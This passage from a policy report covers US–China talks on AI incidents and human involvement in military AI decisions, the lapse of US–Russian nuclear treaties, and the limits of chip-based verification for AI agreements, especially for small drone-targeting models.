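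SALT II set a precedent for notice of exercises by requiring advance warning of some missile launches. Hotlines have a more mixed record. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House called the subject "super intelligence," Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used the term AI. The sentences from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify whether an "incident"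 could involve a weapon.

By November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 20, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. Reuters's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026), AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) and The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) all relay Bessent's remarks, so they count as one source.

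*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement about "major military strikes" and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The difference matters because a single drone attack on a truck is hardly a major strike. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers a soldier who launches a drone and lets it choose its own target. The agreement goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it contains nothing outsiders could check.

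No comparable US–Russian talks on military AI are publicly known. Both countries take part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia has resisted binding rules. Their nuclear agreements have also lapsed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that New START, due to end on February 5, 2021, was extended by five years. It therefore expired in February 2026.

### Checking chips and data centers

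Some researchers want to verify AI agreements through the chips that train and run large models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six overlapping methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

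The basic method resembles Gubrud and Altmann's. Governments would declare where their advanced chips are, and inspectors would check those declarations. During training, the chips or attached devices would regularly save fingerprints of the model. Inspectors could later repeat a short section of the training on trusted computers and see whether it produced the next saved fingerprint. If it didn't, the developer probably trained something other than what it declared. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out a scheme of this kind in 2023.

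The method suits large training runs, because they need thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and weeks of work, but it suits drones badly. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. YOLO's developers say that training the largest standard version 5 model of the program, which has been found in Russian drones, takes about eight days on one Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Even at full speed, that chip would perform fewer than 10²⁰ operations in that time, less than a ten-thousandth of the proposed limit.

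Negotiators could lower the limits, but limits low enough to cover YOLO would also cover university laboratories, hospitals and people with gaming computers. Once a military has trained a small model, it can also copy the file to every drone it owns without using a data center.

Chip monitoring might reveal more about large decision support systems. If the PLA trained its own model on thousands of chips, inspectors could in principle confirm the size of the training run and perhaps some of the data used. But a unit that downloads an open-weight model can run it on a single server, below the draft treaty's threshold. A military data center may also hold war plans and codebreaking software, which few governments would risk exposing to a rival's inspectors.
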